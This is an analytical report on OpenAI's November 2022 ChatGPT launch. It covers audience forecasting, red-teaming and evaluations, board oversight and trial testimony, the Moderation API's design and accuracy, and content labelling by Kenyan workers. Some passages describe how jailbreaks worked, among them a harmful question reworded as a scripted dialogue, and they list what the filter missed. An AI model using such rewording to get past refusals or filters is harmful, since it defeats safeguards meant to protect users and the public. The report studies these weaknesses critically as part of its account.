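To apply this to ChatGPT, one has to say how uncertain the forecast was. Suppose that the possible audience followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits things that grow by multiplying, with a median of 30,000 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.75 in powers of ten. That spread means that the forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of 5.6 in either direction: there would be about a two-thirds chance of between 5,300 and 169,000 users. Nine-tenths of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so:

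log₁₀ Q = log₁₀ 30,000 + 1.28 × 0.75 ≈ 5.44, or Q ≈ 274,000

The plan should therefore cover about 274,000 users, nine times the median guess, even though the forecast itself has not changed. A million users is about two standard deviations above the median, so the chance of reaching that many is about 2 per cent.

The spread is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. Here is the same calculation with other spreads, keeping the median at 30,000 and the cost of a shortage at nine times that of a surplus.

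| Spread (powers of ten) | Typical error | Users to plan for | Chance of passing a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.2 times | 84,000 | About 1 in 150,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 131,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 274,000 | 2 per cent |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 574,000 | 6 per cent |

The 0.35 in the top row roughly corresponds to treating the Slack guesses, mostly between 10,000 and 50,000, as the full range of uncertainty. On that assumption, OpenAI's server capacity of 100,000 would have been generous. But the guesses understate the uncertainty, because they came from people who worked in the same office, had the same evidence and shared a low opinion of GPT-3.5. A typical error of five or six times seems a fairer assumption, since the times GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 took to attract a million people differed by a factor of about seven, though that is only two launches.

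The actual outcome also counts against the narrow range. Reaching a million users would be extremely unlikely on the top row and about 3,000 times more probable on the third, though still unlikely. This does not prove that a spread of 0.75 was right, because a spread of 1.0 fits the outcome even better, and staff in November did not know the outcome.

A better plan would still not have been enough. ChatGPT passed 274,000 users within days, and under the rule, OpenAI would have prepared for a million only if it had treated a shortage as about 46 times as bad as a surplus. Perhaps a shortage was that much worse. A month's pay for an idle reviewer is modest, and the harm from dangerous advice that nobody is checking might be very large, but nobody has published an estimate of either for ChatGPT.

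The rule also assumes that the seller cannot control how many customers turn up, but OpenAI could have done so by admitting people in steps, as it had with DALL·E 2. And the rule doesn't suit every kind of safety work. The number of reviewers and servers needed grows with the number of users, but finding a dangerous fault in the model before release takes about the same effort whether 10,000 people or a million will use it. The size of the audience affects how much harm a missed fault does.

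## How was ChatGPT tested, and who decided that was enough?

Before the launch, OpenAI's staff and outside groups tried to make ChatGPT misbehave, trusted users tried it early, and researchers checked whether its answers were more accurate and safer than those of older models. OpenAI considered ChatGPT acceptable to release because it seemed no worse than models that people could already use. The company has not published the tests or their scores, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from one interview with four of ChatGPT's makers.

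### What the testers did

The four were Schulman, Fedus, Agarwal and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making AI do what its users want. The table lists the kinds of testing they described to Heaven.

| Kind of test | Who did it | What staff later said about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming inside the company | "Everybody at OpenAI", according to Leike | Some unwanted answers, all of kinds that GPT-3.5 also gave |
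| Red-teaming outside the company | "External groups" that Leike did not name | Nothing separate from the staff's own results |
| Early access | "Trusted users" | They gave feedback |
| Beta test of earlier versions, over a few months | Invited testers | They had "positive impressions" |
| Evaluations of accuracy and safety | OpenAI, before launch | ChatGPT seemed "a bit more factual and safe than other models" |

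Leike's "everybody" is hard to reconcile with The Atlantic's report that many employees did not notice the launch. Both could be true if people attacked the model one afternoon without knowing when it would be released. But Leike was more likely speaking loosely about a large group effort.

The early-access programme and the beta may have been the same thing, or at least have shared many testers, such as the friends and family whom Turley emailed every day. These testers could tell OpenAI whether they liked the chatbot, but they were much less likely to find out whether it would explain how to make a weapon, because few people trying a friend's product would ask for that. Testing for misuse was the red-teamers' job, so most of what OpenAI knew about deliberate misuse of ChatGPT must have come from them.

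The red-teamers probably had little time, because Kim told The Verge that the search for security weaknesses began only with the two-week sprint. If she and Schulman both remembered correctly, people outside the company had used versions of the chatbot for months before anybody tried to break it, and the red-teaming had to fit into two weeks that included Thanksgiving. "Security weaknesses" could mean ways to trick the model or ways to break into the website, but the team responded by red-teaming, which suggests the first. Kim's account is one person's memory from two years later, and no other published account confirms or contradicts it.

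### How much could "limited evaluations" show?

Schulman told Heaven that the team's biggest concern was factuality, because the model "likes to fabricate things". The launch post had acknowledged this problem, and Fedus told The Verge that the chatbot "couldn't even do arithmetic". So the team compared ChatGPT with earlier models, and it did slightly better "according to our limited evaluations". Schulman did not say which questions they used or how large the difference was.

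A small improvement takes a lot of testing to establish. Suppose that an older model gets a share p₁ of factual questions wrong and a new one gets p₂ wrong. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of questions each model must answer is roughly:

n ≈ 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

OpenAI gave no error rates, so the ones here are invented. Detecting a fall from 20 per cent to 10 per cent would take about 200 questions per model. Detecting a fall from 20 to 18 per cent, which is closer to "a bit", would take about 6,000. Putting the same questions to both models reduces the number somewhat, but somebody still has to check every answer. With a few hundred questions, the team could have ruled out a much higher error rate, but a slight lead might have been luck.

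Schulman was careful to claim only a slight lead, and his words "did seem" and "limited" fairly describe the evidence, which was weak but still judged sufficient.

### The standard was comparative

According to Heaven, the team "did not do anything different" to prepare for this release, because it had built ChatGPT with the same techniques as before and felt that its bar for earlier models was high enough. Leike did mention "additional" red-teaming, but the team judged the results by the same bar.

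Agarwal and Schulman both explained that bar by comparing ChatGPT with models that were already available. Agarwal said that the team did not see ChatGPT as "a completely new risk". GPT-3.5 had already been released, and "we know that it's already safe enough". Training on human preferences had also taught the new model to refuse many requests. Testers found unwanted outputs, "but they were all things that GPT-3.5 also generates". Schulman said that because InstructGPT and other language models were already available, ChatGPT would be "good to go" as long as it was better than they were on factuality and other safety issues.

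Agarwal was comparing the kinds of fault the models had, while Schulman was comparing their overall quality, and a model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If an old model invents a medicine's dose in one answer out of 100 and a new one does so in five, the new model has no new kind of fault, but the old fault is five times as common. A model could also be more accurate on average and still produce something dangerous that its predecessor never did. OpenAI seems to have believed that ChatGPT passed both tests. But it had only the limited evaluations to judge overall quality, and to rule out new kinds of fault it depended on the red-teamers having found every important one in the time they had.

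Neither version sets an absolute limit, meaning a level of failure that would block a release however other models perform, such as giving usable instructions for suicide more than once in a set number of attempts. None of the four interviewees mentioned such a limit. If there was none, only a fault that GPT-3.5 lacked or a clear drop in accuracy could have stopped the launch on safety grounds.

A sensible argument for comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 is that if someone can already get harmful text from GPT-3.5, holding back ChatGPT prevents very little harm. The risk that matters is the marginal risk, meaning whatever the new release adds. Schulman also pointed out that "you can't wait until your system is perfect to release it". The comparison depends on the old model being available in the same way as the new one, but GPT-3.5's track record came from use by software developers, whose chatbots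 OpenAI restricted.

The record was also shorter than Agarwal's remark implies. The GPT-3.5 family had been in the API for months, as Leike said, but the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 came out only two days before ChatGPT, too late for OpenAI to learn much about how it behaved in public. Schulman's comparison with InstructGPT was better supported, because that model had been in use since the start of the year.

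Judging a new model against earlier ones can also let old faults persist. Under Agarwal's version of the test, a weakness was no reason to hold back a model if the previously released model had the same weakness. Schulman's version was stricter because it required each model to improve on the last, if only by a little.

### "It felt fine"

Agarwal ended her explanation by saying that in terms of risk, "as a research preview", which ChatGPT was initially intended to be, "it felt fine". Her remark is the clearest published sign that the label affected the judgement about safety as well as the publicity, because she called the risk fine specifically for a release of that sort.

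Agarwal may just have been describing what the product was. Heaven edited the interview for length and clarity, and people do not choose every phrase carefully when they talk. Agarwal had already given a complete reason, that the faults were old ones, and Schulman explained the decision without mentioning a preview.

Her other remarks in the same interview make the stronger reading more likely. She said that ChatGPT's popularity had made "a lot of issues that we knew existed really bubble up and become critical". The faults were the same but more people were running into them, so she evidently thought that a fault could be tolerable in a small release and critical in a large one. She also said that a language model for a search engine must behave very differently from one that is "just meant to be a playful chatbot". In both cases she was judging the model by its purpose and audience as well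 as its answers. That is a reasonable way to assess risk, but it means the approval rested partly on a description of the release that stopped being accurate within days. No one at OpenAI has described a second review at that point, although Agarwal said that in the weeks after launch staff went through the worst examples and discussed how to fix them.

The team knew in advance about at least one of the problems that followed, jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its limits. Leike told Heaven that "it's not like we didn't know that jailbreaking was possible before the release". Agarwal said the early jailbreaks were neither very surprising nor something the team had completely missed, because users had to try "convoluted methods" to get a bad answer. Elsewhere in the interview, though, she conceded that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got round the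 refusals. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and thought better choices of training data might have reduced the problem.

The tests seem to have worked reasonably well at finding faults. OpenAI's staff found that the model made things up and that people could trick it, and they released it knowing both. Leike thought it was very hard to anticipate the real safety problems before a system is in use, which is why the company put so much emphasis on watching for problems and reacting to them. The red-teaming was therefore a first pass, and the public did much of the remaining testing after release.

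### What OpenAI has not published

The interviews leave out nearly everything an outsider would need to judge the testing. OpenAI has not said how many people did the red-teaming, how many hours they spent on it, which outside groups helped or what they reported. It has not released the evaluation questions, the scores, or any pass mark the team set beforehand. It has not published a risk assessment for the launch either, and none of the staff who have spoken about the release mentioned one. One may have existed, but everything Agarwal, Leike and Schulman described could have happened without it.

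OpenAI released ChatGPT without a system card, a document that describes a system's known risks, how the developer tested for them and what it did about them. The launch post listed limitations but gave no test results. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, saying it had engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, to probe the model. The card also showed harmful answers from an early version of GPT-4 beside the released version's answers to the same prompts.

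In April 2022, months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published a document on the risks and limitations of DALL·E 2. DALL·E 2 was also a preview, with only a few hundred users at first, so the label alone does not explain why ChatGPT had no such document. The two-week timetable might explain it, or the belief that an updated GPT-3.5 was not a new system and did not need one, but no one involved has given a reason.

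### Who had a say

Fedus and Kim said Schulman had the deciding vote on timing. Schulman told Heaven that after the evaluations "we decided to go ahead with the release". Leike, who ran the alignment team, and Agarwal, who worked on policy, both said they had helped with the testing. Neither said whether anyone outside the product team had the power to stop the launch.

According to a November 2025 Atlantic article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some employees were nervous that OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product, but Altman "forged ahead". The excerpt does not identify these employees or make clear whether they were worried about harm or just embarrassment. Fedus and Kim recalled colleagues who wanted more polish, which sounds like worry about embarrassment.

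The Atlantic's earlier report, which Willison excerpted, said that at least some safety staff learned of the launch only afterwards, so they had no chance to object or prepare. It did not say that OpenAI kept its safety teams out of the decision, and Leike and Agarwal are evidence against that.

### What the board knew

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and was responsible for making sure the company served the non-profit's mission. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University who joined the board in late 2021, said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she told The TED AI Show, a podcast (Fortune, 2024). She was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

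OpenAI answered through Bret Taylor, who had become chair of the board after Altman's return. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Taylor said the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He added, as PYMNTS also reported, that an independent review had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security. Taylor's reply was about why the directors fired Altman, and in it he did not deny that they had learned of the launch from Twitter.

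Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, addressed the issue more directly in a reply published in The Economist. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and had built it on GPT-3.5, which had been available for more than eight months. Agarwal defended the testing on almost the same grounds: there had been little to examine in 2022 because the release was for research and the model was old. Taylor and Summers implied that, for the same reasons, there had been little to tell the board.

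The defence has some force. A board does not expect to hear about every demo, and OpenAI expected this one to attract tens of thousands of people for a short time. How odd the silence was depends on what the directors usually heard about, and the minutes of their meetings are not public. But if accounts that OpenAI hurried the release to get ahead of a rumoured rival are right, Altman had a particular reason to mention it, because a safety-minded non-profit board exists to question such decisions.

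### What witnesses said under oath

Three former directors have since testified under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming it had improperly become a for-profit company. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

On 6 May, Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" and that the "entire board" had complained in the strongest terms. It was the first concern about Altman that she had raised internally, according to The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). In a deposition video played in court the same day, Toner said she had learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very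 informed about things", and the experience had led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Tasha McCauley, a third former director, also testified that Altman had not told the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Some press reports are unclear about the order of events. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) introduced Zilis's evidence as a hint of turmoil while the company "prepared for" the release, which could suggest that the directors objected beforehand. They did not know about the release then, and her words as quoted by The Verge fit a complaint made afterwards. Local News Matters (2026) linked Toner's remark about being used to not being informed to the release of "ChatGPT-4".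 The Verge and the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, linked it to the original launch, which matches what she had said on the podcast two years earlier.

The claim that "the entire board" did not know cannot be literally true either. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors at the time, and Sutskever was asking the model hard questions the night before its release. Only the directors from outside the company did not know.

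These witnesses all had reasons to be unfriendly to Altman. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and felt badly about "the misunderstandings" with the board, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later that month, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But the case was about OpenAI's turn from its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't show who heard about ChatGPT and when. The evidence on that point is strong, because three people agreed under oath and OpenAI's published replies to Toner did not contradict her. The outside directors therefore played no part in deciding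 that the testing was enough.

### Did a safety board review it?

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review potentially risky models before release. Much of the testimony about safety reviews concerns this body and deals with later models, not the launch of ChatGPT.

The most confusing example is McCauley's evidence, reported by Courthouse News, that Altman told the directors three "variants of ChatGPT" had been through the safety board when only one had. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter item about his dismissal, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved one. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same conversation, which would make McCauley's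 "variants" features of GPT-4.

Toner also said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without a review after Altman told the directors it did not need one, Local News Matters reported. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). These episodes damage Altman's credibility about safety reviews in 2023, but they do not show what happened in November 2022.

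None of these reports says whether the Deployment Safety Board examined ChatGPT before its launch. The board may not have been running by then, since "winter 2022" could fall on either side of 30 November. If it was running, one guess is that the team didn't send ChatGPT for review because it believed ChatGPT was not a new risk. Toner said the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also compared making AI models to alchemy, meaning that there was no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe.

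The full court record may contain a better answer. The Verge (2026) reported that before the trial the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, but only parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. At least two of them, Altman and Sutskever, were directly involved in the last days before the launch.

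## What staff, filters and monitoring were ready on launch day?

Leike thought OpenAI could not foresee the real safety problems until people were using ChatGPT, so the company depended heavily on the safeguards it had in place on 30 November to catch them. The model had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and an automatic filter provided a second check. OpenAI also had a small staff, let users report bad answers, and could close accounts. The filter is the best documented of these safeguards because its makers had published a paper about it in August.

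### Refusals inside the model

ChatGPT learned to refuse inappropriate requests through RLHF, in which trainers could rank a refusal above other answers. Under OpenAI's older arrangement, developers had to do most of the work of keeping harmful text out. Steven Adler, who joined the company in December 2020 to run product safety, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* that GPT-3 was "quite unhinged", so developers had to run its answers through OpenAI's content filter and generate a new one when the filter flagged a problem. He called that early filter "really inaccurate", though it was the best OpenAI had.

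A model trained to refuse certain requests needs no separate filter to do so, but its refusals are not guaranteed. It refuses requests that resemble the ones trainers wanted it to refuse, rather than checking them against a list, so rewording a request can get it through. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, saw this while red-teaming GPT-4 in the months before ChatGPT's launch. An early safety-trained version refused a question about mass killing, then answered when he rewrote it as a scripted exchange between a human and an AI. Adler agreed that GPT-4's first refusals were "very brittle".

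Labenz thought ChatGPT was much better at refusing when it came out than the model he compared it with, despite the jailbreaks people soon found. He was one of the few outsiders who could compare the two at the time, but his account is one person's memory, and the other model was unfinished.

### How the Moderation API worked

OpenAI released the Moderation API on 10 August 2022 as a free tool for developers (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). Developers send it text, and it estimates whether the text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT "to warn or block certain types of unsafe content", according to the launch post. OpenAI did not say there whether the filter checked the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both.

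Markov, Zhang and colleagues built the classifier by training a small GPT model to score text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022). It gives separate scores for the worst forms of three of these: sexual content involving children, hate that threatens violence, and extremely graphic violence. Whoever uses the classifier decides what score triggers action. The harassment score was not yet available to developers in August.

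That list does not include fraud, malicious code, bad medical advice or false statements. A well-written phishing email contains no hate, sex or violence, so the classifier was not trained to catch it. The filter also could not help with the team's biggest worry before launch, that the model made things up. Agarwal was one of the paper's eight authors, so at least one of the people who judged ChatGPT's risks knew what the filter covered.

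The researchers' main difficulty in training the classifier was that harmful text is rare. In a random sample of the text passing through OpenAI's API, 3.4 per cent deserved any warning label. Only 0.09 per cent concerned self-harm, and 0.03 per cent was hate that threatened violence. A person reading texts at random would go through about 1,100 to find one example about self-harm. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the half-trained classifier helps to choose what people label next:

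1. They took a large random batch of API traffic, masked personal details and scored every text with the current classifier.
2. They picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. They weighted the selection for variety and sent it to human labellers. Then they retrained the classifier on the results and started again.

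To test this, they started with 6,000 labelled examples and ran three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 texts and added about 2,000 of them to the training set. About 40 per cent of the texts they chose this way deserved a label, compared with 3.4 per cent of those chosen at random. The method found 22 times as many examples of threatening hate as random selection did.

When a category still had too few examples, the researchers had GPT-3 write some. They also wrote templates to correct false associations, because an earlier version had classified the phrase "black women" as hateful.

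### How accurate was it?

Markov and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that get flagged. Lowering the score at which a text is flagged raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the area summarizes this trade-off across all cut-offs. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, while random guessing gives an area of about the share of harmful texts in the test, which can be close to zero for something as rare as self-harm.

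The table gives results on public text, mostly from the web, and on traffic from OpenAI's API. The API results come from an experimental version that the researchers trained on public, synthetic and API examples.

| Category | Public text | API traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Sexual content involving children | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Hate that threatens violence | 0.73 | 0.85 |
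| Violence | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The classifier was very good on sexual content but middling on self-harm, where a miss could matter most. The self-harm score of 0.63 is also uncertain. The API test set had about 5,500 texts, and at the usual rate only five of them would concern self-harm, so either the researchers added extra examples or the score depends on a handful of texts.

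The experiments also give a reason to expect worse results on ChatGPT. When the researchers trained the classifier on public text alone and tested it on API traffic, the self-harm score was 0.06. Adding synthetic examples and labelled API traffic raised it to 0.62. API texts were usually longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate, so a classifier trained without them did badly. The general public's conversations with a chatbot were another new kind of text. The change was probably milder than the one in the experiment, because some customers had built chat products on the API, but OpenAI could not collect much ordinary ChatGPT conversation before launch.

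About 5 per cent of the training examples were in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the classifier on such text. On ChatGPT's second day, Turley was wondering whether all the traffic came from Japan. The classifier also handled typos and deliberately disguised text poorly, and it could give a text a higher hate score just because it contained the word "gay".

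### What a fixed error rate does as the audience grows

OpenAI was open about this in general terms. It wrote in its launch post that it expected the filter "to have some false negatives and positives for now", meaning that the filter would miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text.

The published scores cover every possible cut-off at once, so they do not give the number of errors at the one that OpenAI chose. The error rates here are therefore invented. Suppose that the filter misses 20 per cent of messages about self-harm and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of all others. If users send N messages a day, and a share u of them concern self-harm, then each day there will be

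missed messages = N × u × 0.2

false alarms = N × (1 − u) × 0.001

The table uses the value of u from the API traffic, 0.09 per cent, and an assumed ten messages per user per day. Its audience sizes are a typical staff guess, the server capacity that Hao reported, and the million sign-ups of the first five days.

| Each day | 30,000 users | 100,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 300,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
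| Messages about self-harm | 270 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Missed | 54 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Rightly flagged | 216 | 720 | 7,200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours to review every flag, at a minute each | 9 | 29 | 287 |

The filter is equally accurate in every column, but it fails more people as traffic grows. With 30,000 users, one reviewer could read every flagged message in a long working day. With a million, this would take 36 reviewers working eight hours each, and they would not see the 1,800 messages the filter missed.

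The filter wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand, but more than half of its flags are wrong because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by about 1,100 to one. OpenAI could have caught more harmful messages by acting on lower scores, but that would have produced many more false alarms.

The example assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but the bigger audience brought in more languages and more people trying to beat the filter, and both probably raised the true rates. The example may also overstate the staff needed, since blocking a message or showing a warning takes no human time. OpenAI would have needed the reviewers only if it wanted somebody to read what the filter caught.

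### Who labelled the examples

People had to read and label harmful text before a program could learn to recognise it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported for TIME that in November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text snippets to Kenya, where employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, labelled them. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

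Around three dozen workers did the job, with one team for each subject. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Some of the passages described child abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and that counselling sessions were rare and did not help.

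Sama disputed parts of this, saying that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax and had to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift, not the 150 to 250 that three workers remembered. It said workers could see therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's staff had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it eventually built into ChatGPT. It said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that it had understood workers could opt out of any task without penalty.

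The main facts are solid, since Perrigo saw payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and both companies confirmed the work. The four workers who described the conditions are anonymous, but their accounts largely agree.

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. It then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule. OpenAI called the request for illegal images a miscommunication and said it had not opened the files. Sama's managers told workers that another reason for the cancellation was a February TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

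Sama delivered its last labelled text in March 2022, so none of it could have come from ChatGPT. Perrigo could not establish whether OpenAI also used other labelling firms. He did not name the Moderation API, but the tool OpenAI described to him matches it closely, and it is the only filter that ChatGPT's launch post mentions.

### Feedback buttons and account rules

Users could report bad answers and also tell OpenAI when the filter had blocked something harmless or missed something harmful. The filter reports would have given the company its first labelled examples from ChatGPT itself. OpenAI modelled the accompanying contest partly on bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders who find security holes.

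User reports work for faults that the user notices and dislikes. They are likely to miss an invented date that a student believes, or working malware that a user wanted. Someone also has to read the reports before anyone can act on an unfamiliar problem, and OpenAI did not say who would read them.

OpenAI could close accounts in response to reports, but according to Hao and Warzel's Atlantic article, its safety staff struggled after the launch to automate bans for repeat abusers. Staff therefore had to decide on individual accounts by hand or with improvised tools.

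### How many people did this work?

Nobody has published a reliable count of OpenAI's trust and safety staff in November 2022. Hao puts the whole company at about 300 people. That fits what Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager, told The Pragmatic Engineer, which is that OpenAI grew from about 150 employees in October 2020 to roughly 700 three years later.

Applied, the group that built and ran OpenAI's products, had about 30 engineers and a handful of product managers and designers in the summer of 2022. They looked after the API, Codex and DALL·E 2 as well as the work that became ChatGPT. According to LeadDev's *How OpenAI fought off security threats and GPU shortages to scale ChatGPT* (2023), Morikawa later said the engineering team had 30 people when ChatGPT launched. He was probably describing the same group, so ChatGPT would have had only part of its time.

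Dave Willner, who had written and enforced community rules at Facebook and Airbnb, led trust and safety at launch. He moved to an advisory role in July 2023 after a year and a half in the job, according to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI's trust and safety head steps down*, so he must have started around the beginning of 2022, most of a year before the launch. Murati then took over the team temporarily, according to The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*, but neither article gives the team's size.

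Willner and Todor Markov, the lead author of the moderation paper, discussed their jobs on a 2023 podcast. The episode notes, Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, describe Markov as a researcher who builds moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The hosts' institute, a professional body for people who do this work, also published a short account of the conversation, Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*. It describes a team that worked on long-term questions about AI and also had to stop DALL·E from drawing penises on the day it launched. The team evidently covered several products, though this doesn't show how large it was.

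Other evidence also suggests limited staffing and preparation for ChatGPT in particular. Adler said that he moved from product safety to preparing GPT-4's release shortly before that model finished training, which Brockman dated to about August 2022. Adler had run product safety for more than a year, but he was probably busy with GPT-4 when ChatGPT launched in November. OpenAI also commissioned a panel of skilled forecasters to predict how the public would react to different kinds of GPT-4 release. No one has described a similar exercise for ChatGPT.

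The launch post thanks nearly 90 people by name, including Agarwal and Leike but not Willner, Adler or Markov. Their absence is consistent with the report, quoted by Willison, that some staff in safety functions missed the launch. However, lists of credits are often incomplete, and this one may cover only the people who made the model and its website.

OpenAI had used human reviewers for DALL·E 2's flagged images that spring, so it knew how to run a review queue. It has not said whether anybody reviewed flagged ChatGPT conversations in the first days, or who was monitoring for abuse. Morikawa described how the security team handled one group of attackers, but did not say when this happened. Blocking them would have alerted them that OpenAI had noticed, so staff took the time to send this one group cat-themed answers instead.

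### Developers had names, and ChatGPT's users had accounts

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's main experience of policing language models came from the API. Adler said that besides restricting chatbots there, OpenAI banned some uses, such as illegal surveillance, and allowed others only under certain conditions. His job was to set those rules, detect violations and decide how to respond.

| Control | API | ChatGPT on launch day |
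|---|---|---|
| Who could get in | Developers and companies with an account | Anyone with an account, free |
| Purpose | OpenAI had rules on what customers could build | None asked for |
| Somebody between OpenAI and the person typing | The developer, who could lose access | Nobody |
| Refusals | Depended on the model; few in older ones | Trained into the chatbot |
| Moderation API | Available, but the developer had to add it | Built in |
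| Reports from users | Went to the developer, if to anyone | Went to OpenAI |
| Closing an account | Could shut down a whole product | Stopped one person |

ChatGPT launched without the controls that depended on knowing the customer. A company with a product on the API had paying users to lose, which gave it a reason to police them. OpenAI could negotiate with the company, as it did with Rohrer over Samantha, and one decision applied to everyone who used the product. With ChatGPT, OpenAI had a million separate customers who had invested nothing and had not said what they wanted the chatbot for, so it could enforce its rules only by monitoring what they typed.

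ChatGPT was better protected than the API in other respects. OpenAI decided when ChatGPT's filter ran, whereas an API developer might leave it out. OpenAI also received complaints directly and could change the model's behaviour for everyone at once. The API's controls were looser in practice than the rules suggest, because OpenAI knew the developer but usually not the people using the developer's product. Adler said that when a competitor allowed some use without a safeguard, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI should allow that use too. He found the reasoning fair in a single case but feared that companies would keep loosening their safeguards in response to one another.

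OpenAI has since built much of what the consumer site lacked at launch. In a 2024 document on enforcement, OpenAI listed penalties for ChatGPT users, from disabling a shared conversation to terminating an account. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a trained team that reviews reports with the help of automated systems, and an internal version of the Moderation API that checks both users' messages and ChatGPT's answers.

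## What failed when traffic passed the plan, and was the forecast to blame?

ChatGPT's first day went about as OpenAI expected. Then, in the middle of the night, traffic jumped and the chatbot became very slow. The engineers wondered whether this was a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods a website with requests to knock it offline, until they realised the requests came from Japan, where people were awake. Morikawa told this story in a 2023 talk, according to notes that nrasadi (2023) posted online. This is presumably the traffic that Turley attributed to Japanese Reddit users.

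Over the next few months the servers failed repeatedly, staff could see little of what people were doing with the chatbot, and those who dealt with abuse could not keep up. The low forecast probably contributed, because OpenAI had provided servers for only 100,000 users. But it doesn't fully explain these problems, since traffic exceeded the forecast within a week and several of them lasted for months.

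### What ran out

On OpenAI's podcast, Turley said that the company ran out of GPUs and database connections, and that some of its suppliers limited how many requests it could send them. "Nothing was really set up to run a product," he said.

GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do a language model's arithmetic. When they were all busy, people trying to use ChatGPT saw a notice that it was at capacity. Morikawa said in *Scaling ChatGPT*, an article in the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that this notice was literally true. An ordinary website can rent more machines when it gets busy, often automatically, but OpenAI had no more GPUs to buy or rent.

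Morikawa gave that interview more than a year after the launch, and the shortage may have been milder in December 2022, but OpenAI's GPUs were under strain early on. According to a summary of Hao's book *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki, one engineer refused to socialise at a party because "all the GPUs are melting".

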